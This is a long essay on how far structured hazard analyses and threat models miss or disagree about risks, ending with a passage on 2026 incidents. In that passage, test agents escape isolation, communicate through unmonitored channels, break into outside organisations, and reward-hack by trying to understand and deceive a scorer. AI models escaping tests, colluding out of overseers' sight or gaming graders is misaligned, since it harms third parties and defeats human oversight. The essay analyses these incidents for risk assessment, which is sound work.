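Neither a long repository nor a regulator's decision to add a category proves that a developer's short list omits anything serious. One useful test would be to fix the list in advance and compare it with later events. At the end of each year, an outside group could collect every incident above a certain level of harm, whatever its cause, and count how many fell outside the listed domains. If 2 out of 40 did, that would suggest the list was working, but a list that missed 15 would be hard to defend. The group would need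 to include harms found through audits, or its count would share the bias of news coverage. It would also have to rely mostly on moderate incidents, which may be a poor guide to catastrophes that have never happened.

Developers could get an answer sooner by giving two teams the same system and the same number of hours, with one team working from the short list and the other from all 24 subdomains. Judges who did not know which team reported each hazard would rate the findings by the developer's own severity criteria. If the second team found severe hazards outside the short list, the list would be too short. If it found only minor ones and overlooked important steps in a biological attack, that would support the argument for concentrating effort.

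The hardest cases are slow harms that developers have left to other policies. For these, the most useful evidence would be how long the harm went on before it was corrected. A developer that finds age bias in hiring in its first quarterly audit can reasonably leave hiring off its list of catastrophes. If the bias is discovered only through a lawsuit eight years later, the policies that justified leaving hiring off the list have failed.

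## How much structured analyses miss

Researchers can test a short list of severe harms by comparing it with later events. They can test a method of analysis in much the same way, by comparing its results with an **answer key** that substitutes for the full list of the system's hazards. Every published figure for recall depends on who wrote the answer key.

Suppose a team finds ten real hazards in the example system. If the key pools this team's list with another team's and has 14 entries, the team's recall is 0.71. If a panel of specialists writes a key with 40 entries, including the same ten, the team's recall is 0.25. The work is the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only the first figure would think the analysis was nearly finished.

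Researchers have measured what analysts miss by comparing their findings with participants' pooled answers, published catalogues or past accidents. Most studied ordinary software or industrial equipment, so their figures don't transfer directly to a frontier model. The reasons analysts missed things are more likely to carry over.

### HAZOP guidewords against unguided review

In *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases* (2015), Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues tested their own adaptation of HAZOP on a written software specification. It described 33 tasks, such as applying for a university place, as 156 steps in which everything goes to plan. Participants spent an hour alone listing events that could interrupt each step, such as an expired credit card. Half worked however they liked. The others applied HAZOP's guidewords to each step, asking, for instance, what would happen if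 the data were missing or the user acted too late.

The researchers ran the experiment with 18 students and then with 82 professionals, and discarded 18 of the professionals' records as incomplete. They measured completeness as the share of the known events that a participant found in the steps they reached.

| | Unguided | With guidewords |
|---|---|---|
| Students: completeness | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Students: steps per minute | 2.23 | 0.64 |
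| Professionals: completeness | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Professionals: steps per minute | 1.77 | 1.04 |

The guidewords helped both groups, but even the students who used them missed about three-quarters of the events. The students did better than the professionals, perhaps because they had practised this kind of specification more recently.

The guidewords also slowed people down so much that they may have found fewer events overall. In an hour, the average unguided student covered about 134 steps and the average student with guidewords about 38. If the events were spread evenly over the steps, the unguided students found more than twice as many in total, and the unguided professionals also found more than those with guidewords. Guidewords are therefore the better choice for a team with enough time to finish. A team that has one afternoon for a large system might do better to read through it all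 quickly and use the guidewords only on the parts that look most dangerous.

Jurkiewicz and colleagues built the key by pooling the participants' answers and removing those they considered invalid or out of scope. It omits any event that no participant thought of, so true completeness may be even lower. The researchers also removed whole categories that software engineers normally specify elsewhere, including 339 entries about failures inside the system, 68 about timeouts and 42 about permissions. A safety analyst would want all of these. In the example system, a login that keeps working after staff have suspended the account is a permissions problem.

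The result applies most directly to the procedures around an AI model, such as reading a flag and suspending an account, since the model itself has no single intended use. HAZOP is also normally done by a team, which would probably find more hazards than one person working alone.

### STRIDE with the catalogue open

The students who tried STRIDE had much more help. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students they taught at the University of Leuven. The students worked in 14 teams over three years and analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. They had a handbook with 12 diagrams of typical threats, and the answer key consisted of the threats in those diagrams that applied to the system. A team needed to give only one example of each.

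In the first two years, the average team found 21 of roughly 60 threats and reported about five incorrect ones. Average precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, the system already had some security controls and the teams drew much larger diagrams. Precision was 0.76, recall was 0.31, and the teams found 0.5 correct threats per hour.

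Teams varied widely around these averages. One found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. The hours a team spent did not explain how many threats it found. Teams missed the most threats in the denial of service category, which includes overwhelming staff with false alarms. They overlooked almost three of these threats for each one they found.

The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues suspect that they didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them. A developer should therefore not take its analysts' confidence as a sign that they have finished.

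The low recall suggests that giving analysts a full catalogue, such as ATLAS, doesn't ensure that they will consider every entry. The researchers saw no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting, and had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the teams. A developer could require a written answer for every entry, which would probably raise recall but take much longer.

This kind of key also penalises people for finding new threats. The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the handbook, so a student who discovered a real threat that the handbook lacked would have lowered their team's precision without raising its recall. That may not matter much for a newspaper's website, but it is a serious problem for AI, where some of the most important threats are new. Judges using a catalogue from before language models might have marked prompt injection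 as a mistake.

STRIDE still seemed to help the students. In the third year, the teams wrote rules for who could use the system, once before the analysis and once after. The first set didn't cover deleting information and assumed that the software would work as intended. After the analysis, the teams added further protections in case one failed. No comparison group simply spent more time thinking, so STRIDE may explain only part of the improvement.

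### Putting the serious risks first

Missing two-thirds of the threats is less worrying if the missing ones are minor. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues looked at whether analysts could find more of the serious threats by deciding in advance what mattered most. They gave each of two teams of industry specialists, seven people in all, six hours to analyse an app for updating vehicle software. One team used ordinary STRIDE, which ranks threats after finding them. The other used a risk-first version, in which analysts identify the most valuable assets, follow them through the diagram and skip the rest.

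| | Ordinary STRIDE | Risk-first STRIDE | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Reports too vague to judge | 15 | 0 | – |

The risk-first team found twice as many high-priority threats as the ordinary team, including all four that the ordinary team found. It spent longer working out how each attack would happen and whether it was feasible. The ordinary team finished about an hour early, and its reports included entries such as "The phone can be hacked", with no explanation of how.

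The researchers gave both teams a precision of 1.0 because neither reported anything clearly wrong. But 15 of the ordinary team's 27 reports were too vague to judge. If we count those as failures, its precision falls to 0.44.

Only one team used each method, so the difference could easily come from the people rather than the methods. The risk-first team had an extra member, a trainee, and Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect how each team worked together. Several of the researchers worked at the vehicle manufacturer Volvo. The study also had no independent list of threats to check against, so a serious threat that both teams overlooked would not appear in the results.

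The finding gives some support to AI developers who concentrate on a few severe harms, but it depends on knowing which assets are valuable. The specialists on the vehicle app had worked for the company for about ten years. An AI developer can identify some assets just as easily, such as the model's weights, but may not know which of a new model's abilities are dangerous until somebody has used them.

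### STPA against fault trees and FMEA

Advocates of STPA often claim that it finds more than older methods do. The lecture slides *UMich Aero Lecture*, for example, cite "controlled studies" in which it found more causal scenarios. In the best-known experiment, *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner trained participants in fault trees, FMEA and STPA and asked them to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective and fault trees the least, but STPA took the longest. Participants found the methods about equally easy to use and understand.

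Abdulkhaleq and Wagner argue that recall probably matters more than speed when lives are at stake. That is reasonable for a single system with a generous deadline. But a developer that releases a new model every few months has limited use for an analysis that finishes after the release, so speed affects how many hazards it finds in time. The researchers planned to repeat the work with industry safety specialists, whose results might differ from those of people who had just learned the methods in a tutorial.

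Case studies have found less of a difference. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. Rismani and colleagues' analyses of image generators also produced similar numbers of findings with each method. Neither study had an independent list of the hazards present, so both methods could have missed most of them. This would still be possible if STPA had found more hazards than FMEA.

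The results of comparisons like these can also change when the experiments are repeated. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) describes an experiment in which a method based on diagrams found threats more effectively than one based on text. When the same research group ran it again, the two methods performed equally well. Mbaka and Tuma's own study, with 45 students, compared two versions of STRIDE, one that goes through a diagram element by element and one that goes through it interaction by interaction. They could show neither that the two versions differed in precision or speed nor that they were equivalent. The experiment they were replicating had found a difference in recall, which they did not measure.

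It is therefore too early to say that STPA has better recall than FMEA on AI systems. The kind of trial that Mylius recommends should have different people use each method, and neither group should choose the answer key.

### Google's four incidents

Past accidents are a more demanding test of an analysis, because they include things that analysts failed to imagine. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of one of the company's services. Mylius, citing Google's account, reports that they found defects and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

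This is some of the best evidence that STPA finds real problems, because the outages actually happened. But to calculate recall, we also need to know the total number of major incidents. Finding the causes of four would be excellent if the service had five in the period, but if it had 40, the engineers might have missed nine-tenths of them. The engineers may also have known about the outages before they began the analysis, which would have made the relevant defects easier to find. Google ran the pilot and judged the results itself.

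Google has since described one outage in more detail, in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024). A program automatically reduced the computing resources of any service that seemed to be using less than its share. In 2021, it received incorrect information about an important service and scheduled a large cut. The cut was set to take effect several weeks later so that somebody could intervene, but the system sent no warning, and the cut caused a major outage.

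This closely resembles the example system's unread flag, so an STPA analyst would find it familiar. Checking each component would probably not have revealed it, because the program did what its designers intended with the information it had. Google's engineers say that the possibility of incorrect usage data "quickly jumped out" when they analysed the program, but they don't say whether the analysis came before or after the outage.

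Google reports that each analysis takes a few engineer-weeks and that its analyses have found hundreds of scenarios. Those could be a large or small share of the scenarios that exist. To measure recall, Google could describe a service as it was five years ago to engineers who had never heard of its later incidents, then count how many of those incidents appeared in their analysis.

AI developers could run the same test on their monitoring and deployment software, which resembles what Google studied. But as with the test of a short list, a good result on ordinary incidents would be weak evidence about catastrophes.

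### Omissions that readers do not notice

Developers often rely on reviewers to find what the analysts left out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) gives a reason to doubt that this will work. The researchers showed people fault trees for a car that fails to start and asked them to estimate how likely the different causes were. The trees had between four and eight branches, because the researchers had removed whole groups of causes from some of them.

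Suppose a full tree for the example system divides the reasons for a late suspension into faults in the filters (35% of cases), delays by staff (30%), faults in the suspension software (20%) and everything else (15%). If somebody removes the branch for staff, a careful reader should move its cases into "everything else", which would rise to 45%. A reader who doesn't notice the omission will leave "everything else" at about 15% and attribute the rest to the filters and the software.

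People in the experiment mostly made this mistake. The researchers describe them as "quite insensitive" to what was missing. People also judged the same causes to be more important when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one. A framework with three entries for cyberattacks and two for loss of control might mislead its readers in the same way.

Most adults know that a car needs a battery and fuel, but far fewer know how a frontier developer handles flags or who can withdraw a model. So reviewers of an AI developer's analysis may well notice even less of what is missing. The experiment doesn't prove this, since professional reviewers whose job is to look for gaps may do better than people estimating probabilities. But it suggests that a developer should give reviewers the system's description before they see the analysis. They can then write their own list of causes without being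 swayed by how complete the developer's tree looks.

### Whether a method can guarantee completeness

Some advocates of structured analysis claim that it is exhaustive. Google's 2024 article presents STPA as a way "to find all of the scenarios" that could lead to an unsafe command, and slides by Google (2025) describe the output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

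This claim is partly correct. STPA's four forms of unsafe control action cover every case, so an analyst who checks all four for each command in the diagram can't overlook a *type* of unsafe command. An ordinary workshop has no comparable check for completeness, because participants stop when they run out of ideas.

An analyst can ask every question and still miss some of the answers, because they have to imagine the circumstances in which a late suspension would do harm, and there may be dozens. The process industries have used HAZOP and FMEA since the late 1960s, yet Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, still count the quality of human imagination among the main difficulties. The students with the STRIDE handbook missed most of the answers even though they only had to recognise ones that somebody else had written,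 which is a much easier task.

The diagram also limits how many hazards analysts can find. Suppose the example system has 20 real hazards, of which 16 involve the people, software and commands in the control structure. If the analysts find 12 of those 16, their recall within the diagram is 0.75, but their recall for the system is 12/20, or 0.60. Even with unlimited time and perfect imagination, they could reach only 16/20, or 0.80, unless they changed the diagram.

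A more detailed STPA diagram leads to better questions but gives the analyst more chances to leave something out. A broad enough diagram could include everything, for instance by using one box for the whole company and another for the model. The weekend rota would then be somewhere inside the company box, but the analyst would have only a few very general questions, such as when the company might act too late, and little reason to think of the rota.

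Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that choosing the right level of detail was a major challenge in a two-day workshop run by Google's trainers, and that people need experience and expert guidance to draw useful control structures. A typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. The analyst has to decide how to represent millions of lines of code in those boxes, and the method can't guarantee a correct decision.

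The problem is worse for AI agents, because a single command can have almost any effect. Google's resource program could reduce a number by too much or too little, so an analyst had a reasonable chance of considering the important cases. In the example system, the control action "run code" covers every program the model could write. The analyst can ask when running code would be unsafe, but no finite list of answers would cover every program. A developer could narrow the question by limiting what the code can access. Most of the programs nobody thought of would then be unable to do much damage.

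A developer can honestly claim that its analysis is complete for a particular diagram and set of questions. It should then list what the diagram leaves out, since readers are unlikely to notice. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a chemical plant study from Denmark's Risø laboratory, Taylor (1981) argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate. For the example system, the developer might write that it had asked all four questions about six control actions, but had not examined its suppliers, its competitors or what the model's code does after it reaches a customer's network. An outsider could then start with the suppliers instead of rechecking the six control actions.

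## Whether separate teams find the same risks

An outsider who redoes the analysis, instead of checking the developer's version, may well produce a different list of risks. Suppose the developer of the example system hires a team that includes a former customer support manager. The manager knows how people abuse appeals, so the team reports that an attacker could recover a suspended account by claiming that someone stole the password. A second team, which has a network engineer instead, never thinks about appeals but notices the login that stays valid for three days after a suspension. Both teams are competent and use the same method, so the list the developer gets depends partly on who is on the team it hires.

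If two developers submit risk lists of different lengths, a regulator can't tell whether the shorter one describes a safer system or comes from a less imaginative team. Agreement between teams is easier to measure than recall, because researchers can give separate teams the same task and compare the results without having a complete list of the real risks.

### Two contractors with the same requirement

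The UK's Ministry of Defence paid two contractors to develop competing designs for the same equipment. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, describes how independent safety auditors compared the contractors' lists of hazards halfway through the work and again at the end. Both contractors followed the same safety standard and used HAZOP together with checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three closely related tasks, and the other spent 350.

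| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the first contractor's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on the second contractor's list | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Agreement (both ÷ at least one) | 39% | 76% |

The halfway figures leave out some optional features that the ministry later dropped. Agreement was only 34% when those features were included. One contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed inadequate ventilation, both of which seem obvious in hindsight. Some of the disagreement was legitimate, because the two designs had some different hazards.

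Agreement had roughly doubled by the end, but the auditors had to use some judgement to decide which entries matched. One contractor wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level", which might also cover noise that reveals a position to the enemy. One contractor listed stressful conditions, poor training and poor manuals where the other wrote only "Human error". A different auditor made each comparison, without seeing the earlier results. This kept the first auditor from influencing the second, but the second may have matched entries more generously, which could explain part of the increase.

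The contractors also disagreed about the severity of some hazards that both had found. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared. In two cases, one contractor rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. The differences in ratings often had reasonable explanations, such as one design using more toxic materials.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs for clients, claims an 80% overlap between equivalent expert teams at several sites. It has an interest in the method's reputation and gives no data for the figure.

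Caseley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Suokas, who measured what share of the hazards found in an experiment each analyst or team had found. With HAZOP, this share reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted events that could lead to an accident and the lasting conditions behind them. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so hiring more senior people may not solve the problem.

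### Estimating what both teams missed

Analysts can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same calculation, called **capture-recapture**, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, tag and release some animals, and later check how many in a second catch have tags.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards in the example system, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24 hazards, or 75%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the first team also found about 75% of the total. Its 30 hazards are therefore 75% of 40. In general:

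estimated total = (first team's hazards × second team's hazards) ÷ shared hazards

Here, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40 hazards. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, which leaves an estimated four that neither team found.

The result depends on how strictly the entries are matched. If a stricter judge accepted only 15 of the 18 matches, the estimated total would rise to 48 and the number missed to nine. The two contractors' halfway lists gave an estimate of 67.5 hazards, but by the end they had only 46 between them. The halfway estimate was probably too high, either because the auditor had failed to match some entries or because each design had hazards of its own.

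Shared training has the opposite effect, and it is harder to correct. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that no hazard is easier to find than another. In practice, people who have taken the same courses and read the same catalogues tend to find the same things. Suppose the example system really has 60 hazards, 20 of them familiar from training and 40 unfamiliar:

| | Familiar hazards | Unfamiliar hazards | All hazards |
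|---|---|---|---|
| Real total | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| First team finds | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Second team finds | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Both find | 16 | 2 | 18 |

The lists are the same as before, so the formula still gives a total of 40. But the teams have missed 24 hazards, not four. The familiar hazards produced most of the overlap and made both lists look nearly complete. Another 15 hazards that neither team's training had prepared it to notice would not change the lists or the estimate.

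At the end of the defence project, the formula estimated a total of 46.9 hazards, and the contractors had found 46. This is weak evidence that they had found nearly everything, because both had used the same standard and similar techniques. The formula would be at least as unreliable for the outcomes that frontier developers list in their frameworks, because the developers have borrowed from one another. If two developers each listed eight outcomes and shared seven, the formula would estimate a total of about 9.1, which would suggest that they had missed almost nothing beyond the nine they listed between them.

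The estimate is most useful as a warning. If it is well above the number of risks found and somebody has checked the matches, the developer should keep looking. A low estimate should reassure the developer only if the teams had very different backgrounds, such as hospital security and AI research.

### Chemical plants in the European exercises

The contractors were analysing different designs, so it is hard to know how much of their disagreement came from the analysts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre avoided this problem by having many teams assess the same plant. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that 11 teams from several EU countries took part in its first exercise on chemical hazards, between 1988 and 1990. The plant was an ammonia store, according to a project record in CORDIS, the EU's research database. The teams' final results differed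 greatly, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail.

A second project, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and tried to find those causes. Seven experienced teams from six countries analysed an ammonia store with refrigerated and pressurised tanks, pipelines, and places for ships and trucks to unload. They read the same documents, visited the site, and received answers to their questions. Each team chose its own way of identifying hazards. Some worked back from an accident to its causes, some used HAZOP or SWIFT, and some relied on checklists.

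*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the scenarios the teams selected differed "substantially in detail", but that every team identified the most important hazardous events. This suggests that a competent team is unlikely to overlook the biggest danger at a well-understood kind of plant. However, ammonia stores have a long record of accidents and published checklists, and AI systems have neither to the same extent.

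Teams that find the same hazard can still recommend different safeguards if they disagree about its causes. Suppose two teams both report that the example system's staff may suspend an account too late. One team blames the unread queue and the need for a manager's signature. The other blames the login that still works after the suspension and the code already inside the hospital's network. A developer acting on the first report would pay for weekend cover, while one acting on the second would make logins expire sooner.

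The teams' estimates differed much more than their lists of major events:

| Estimate | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a particular pipe ruptures, with each team's own assumptions | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 |
| The same chance, with common assumptions | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 217,000 | 6 |
| Average distance within which a resident's yearly risk of death is at least 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
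| Number of deaths that an accident would reach or exceed once in 100,000 years | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

Much of the disagreement about the pipe came from ordinary choices. One team considered 10 metres of it and another 900. One assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year, and others assumed it was always in use. Teams also took different failure rates from databases, sometimes from the same one. When the teams agreed on the length and hours of use, the largest estimate fell from 20,000 times the smallest to about six times.

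Common assumptions did not help with every event. For a broken connection between a truck and its unloading arm, the highest estimate was still 14,000 times the lowest. The team with the highest estimate had divided the event into four causes, including a truck moving by accident and a badly connected joint. It found published data for only one of them, and its guesses about the other three made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic and note that discarding it would bring the estimates much closer together. That agreement would come from excluding the team that had listed more ways for the connection to fail.

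Some of the disagreement arose because teams used the same term for different events. To some teams, a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant that its entire contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team meant that 40% of the roof had broken. Anyone who compared only the scenario names would have thought these teams agreed. AI developers who list "loss of control" could also mean different things by it.

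Six teams calculated frequencies, and although their figures differed hugely, they largely agreed on which events were most and least likely. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent safeguards would have to fail, and ranked the same event among the most likely. It ranked a broken connection to a ship among the least likely events, although four of the other teams ranked it among the most likely. Counting safeguards can mislead because several weak ones may protect less than a single strong one. An AI developer could make this mistake by treating filters, flags and human review as three good layers of protection without checking how often each one works.

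### Assumptions that remove threats

*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examines threat models by people who had far fewer reasons to differ than the teams from six countries. In sessions of two and a half hours, 91 master's students and five security experts each applied STRIDE to the same online service for delivering invoices and payslips. They all used the same data-flow diagram and considered only four of STRIDE's six kinds of threat. The students had also attended the same lecture and worked on the service during their course. The resulting 96 threat models contained 640 written assumptions.

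The students used 58% of their assumptions to exclude threats, and the experts used 74% of theirs. The average student listed about seven threats and made about four assumptions that excluded others. One assumption was that employees had been trained and therefore had strong passwords, which they kept only in their heads. Anyone who accepts this can stop considering guessed or stolen passwords.

Two analysts with the same diagram can find different threats because they make different assumptions. In the study, one assumption was that the company's email provider was trustworthy, and another was that outside services were not malicious but still should not be trusted. An analyst who makes the first assumption has a reason to ignore threats that come through the provider, while one who makes the second has to consider them. In the example system, an analyst who assumes that staff read every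 flag within an hour rules out the weekend attack without discussing it.

The researchers judged only 39 of the students' 602 assumptions to be implausible, but 23 of the 91 students had made at least one of them. One student wrote that a document's delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, when they revealed who had received and read it. Analysts have to exclude some threats because they don't have time to investigate them all, but a false assumption can exclude a real threat without the written analysis showing that anything is missing.

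Van Landuyt and Joosen studied the assumptions and did not measure how much the 96 lists of threats overlapped. Their work does suggest that lists differ partly because teams make different assumptions. A hazard that appears on only one list may be one that the other team considered and dismissed, so a developer should compare two teams' assumptions before comparing their hazards.

### Whether it is enough that others can check

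Defenders of structured methods can reply that they never promised identical results. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative safety methods, whose purpose is to let others audit the analysts' judgements, not to eliminate those judgements. They present their own findings as one defensible application of each method.

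The second ammonia exercise supports this reply. The organisers traced a 20,000-fold disagreement about a pipe to the pipe's length, its hours of use and the choice of data, and then removed most of the disagreement. They could do this because the teams had recorded their assumptions, which a workshop that produced only a list of worries would not have done.

But the reply depends on analysts recording enough for someone else to follow. In the STRIDE study, 70% of the students' assumptions stated a condition, such as encrypted passwords, without explaining how it affected the analysis. If the condition later turned out to be false, a reader would not know which threats to reconsider. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the condition and the threats it excludes, which would take a few extra minutes for each assumption.

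Even with a perfect written record, an auditor can only check judgements that somebody made. If a team never thought about appeals, its report contains no decision about appeals to question. An auditor might notice the omission, but people are often poor at seeing what is missing from an analysis that looks complete. A second team that has not read the first team's report is more likely to think of appeals. A written record is therefore a good way to handle disagreement about hazards the first team considered, but a second team's list is still needed to help find hazards the first team missed.

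The published analyses of AI systems don't show how much separate teams would disagree. Carlucci and colleagues, Mylius, and Rismani and colleagues each relied on a single analyst or team, so readers can check their reasoning but can't tell which findings a second team would have reproduced.

A trial could borrow a design from the first ammonia exercise. According to another CORDIS record, one participant planned to run a risk-assessment program in a fast mode and a detailed mode, while a Dutch ministry independently ran the fast one. The organisers could then compare two teams using one method, and one team using two methods. An AI developer could give the same description of its system to four teams, two using STPA and two reasoning as attackers. If the two STPA teams differed from each other as much as they differed from the attackers, the developer would learn that its choice of people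 mattered at least as much as its choice of method. The defence contractors took roughly 350 hours to do their three tasks. If each team took about that long, the trial would take around 1,400 hours, less than a year's work for one person.

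## Whether the threat models in use foresaw the incidents of 2026

Two teams can agree about a system's risks and both be wrong, so developers also need to compare their threat models with later events. They had a chance to do this in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill. Both companies had already published a good deal about how their models might cause harm. Three questions help to judge whether such documents foresaw an incident:

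1. Did anyone name this kind of harm?
2. Did anyone describe the pathway that led to it?
3. Did anyone write down the assumption that turned out to be false?

The third is the most useful in practice because an engineer can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, but can do little with a general warning about loss of control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and it ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. They obtained credentials and copied four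 private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how so many agents became involved. They were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

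Several documents had named this kind of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered models that attack well-defended systems without human help, and both the EU code and California's SB 53 covered loss of control. The closest warning was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people knowing.

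The companies' frameworks covered this kind of harm only at a much larger scale. The break-in was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so an analyst using that threshold could have dismissed it.

Developers had described parts of the pathway. Carlucci and colleagues collected many of the relevant documents for their June analysis of AI agents at a frontier developer. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview recorded cases in which the model got around restrictions to reach the internet or found credentials. OpenAI had reported agents calling other copies of the same model to bypass restrictions. But a reader would have had to combine these observations to imagine hundreds of agents finding each other during a test and attacking another company.

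The answer to the third question is mixed. The agents' isolation depended partly on their having no unmonitored way to communicate. Anthropic had questioned this assumption in an April risk report, where it conceded that "models will discover unmonitored channels". But the incident happened at OpenAI, which says its network controls were meant to prevent unauthorised traffic. OpenAI had therefore considered the danger. Its mistake was to rely on blocking direct internet access when the agents could still reach a shared service that was connected to the internet.

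### The three organisations and the British test

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* adds that the earliest cases were in April. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

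These models could reach the internet without having to escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that another organisation, which was hosting the tests, had left access open by mistake. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website.

Anthropic blames the incidents on two tendencies that it had described in earlier system cards. One is "motivated reasoning", in which a model may have interpreted evidence that it was on the real internet in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other is a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage, aided chemical weapons research* (2026) reports that the February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 had also noted unauthorised actions, such as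 sending emails.

The METR report and the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues are harder to use as predictions because they appeared in May and June, after the first breach in April. However, Anthropic did not discover the breaches until July, so hindsight could not have influenced either document.

The pathway was only partly familiar. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers already recognised badly configured test environments as a way for a capable model to escape, but here the false assumption was that an outside tester had configured its environment correctly. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The plan of operation that Carlucci and colleagues compiled from public documents also has no section on tests by outside organisations. That omission is weak evidence by itself, because they were studying internal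 use, but it fits Anthropic's account.

Closing the accidental connections would not have prevented all the incidents. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it was relying on the model to stay within its task, or on someone to stop it if it did not.

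Companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic also had warning signs. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Google and Meta took part in that assessment.

### What the investigators found about mistaken assumptions

One assumption was that the agents could complete their tasks in the intended way. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard, but an agent that cannot succeed honestly has more reason to look for another way.

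OpenAI had rewarded this kind of persistence by accident. In **reward hacking**, a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's review of the research model's training found that cheating and attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in the surrounding software had both increased as training went on. Agents that had more time to reason also used the message board more. Developers often give a model extra time in tests to see the most it can do, but here the extra time also made the test more dangerous.

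According to METR, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers within hours of starting the message board. But they thought the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they wanted to learn how it worked in order to deceive it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

METR therefore thinks the main motive for the attack was to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for a threat model because an analyst who expected agents to steal answers might only have hidden the answers better, which would not have removed the motive METR describes.

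OpenAI says that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by human attention and coordination. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when engineers assess them separately. An attack tree would need to allow for this, because a route that costs one attacker $40,000 may cost far less for each of several hundred agents that share their work.

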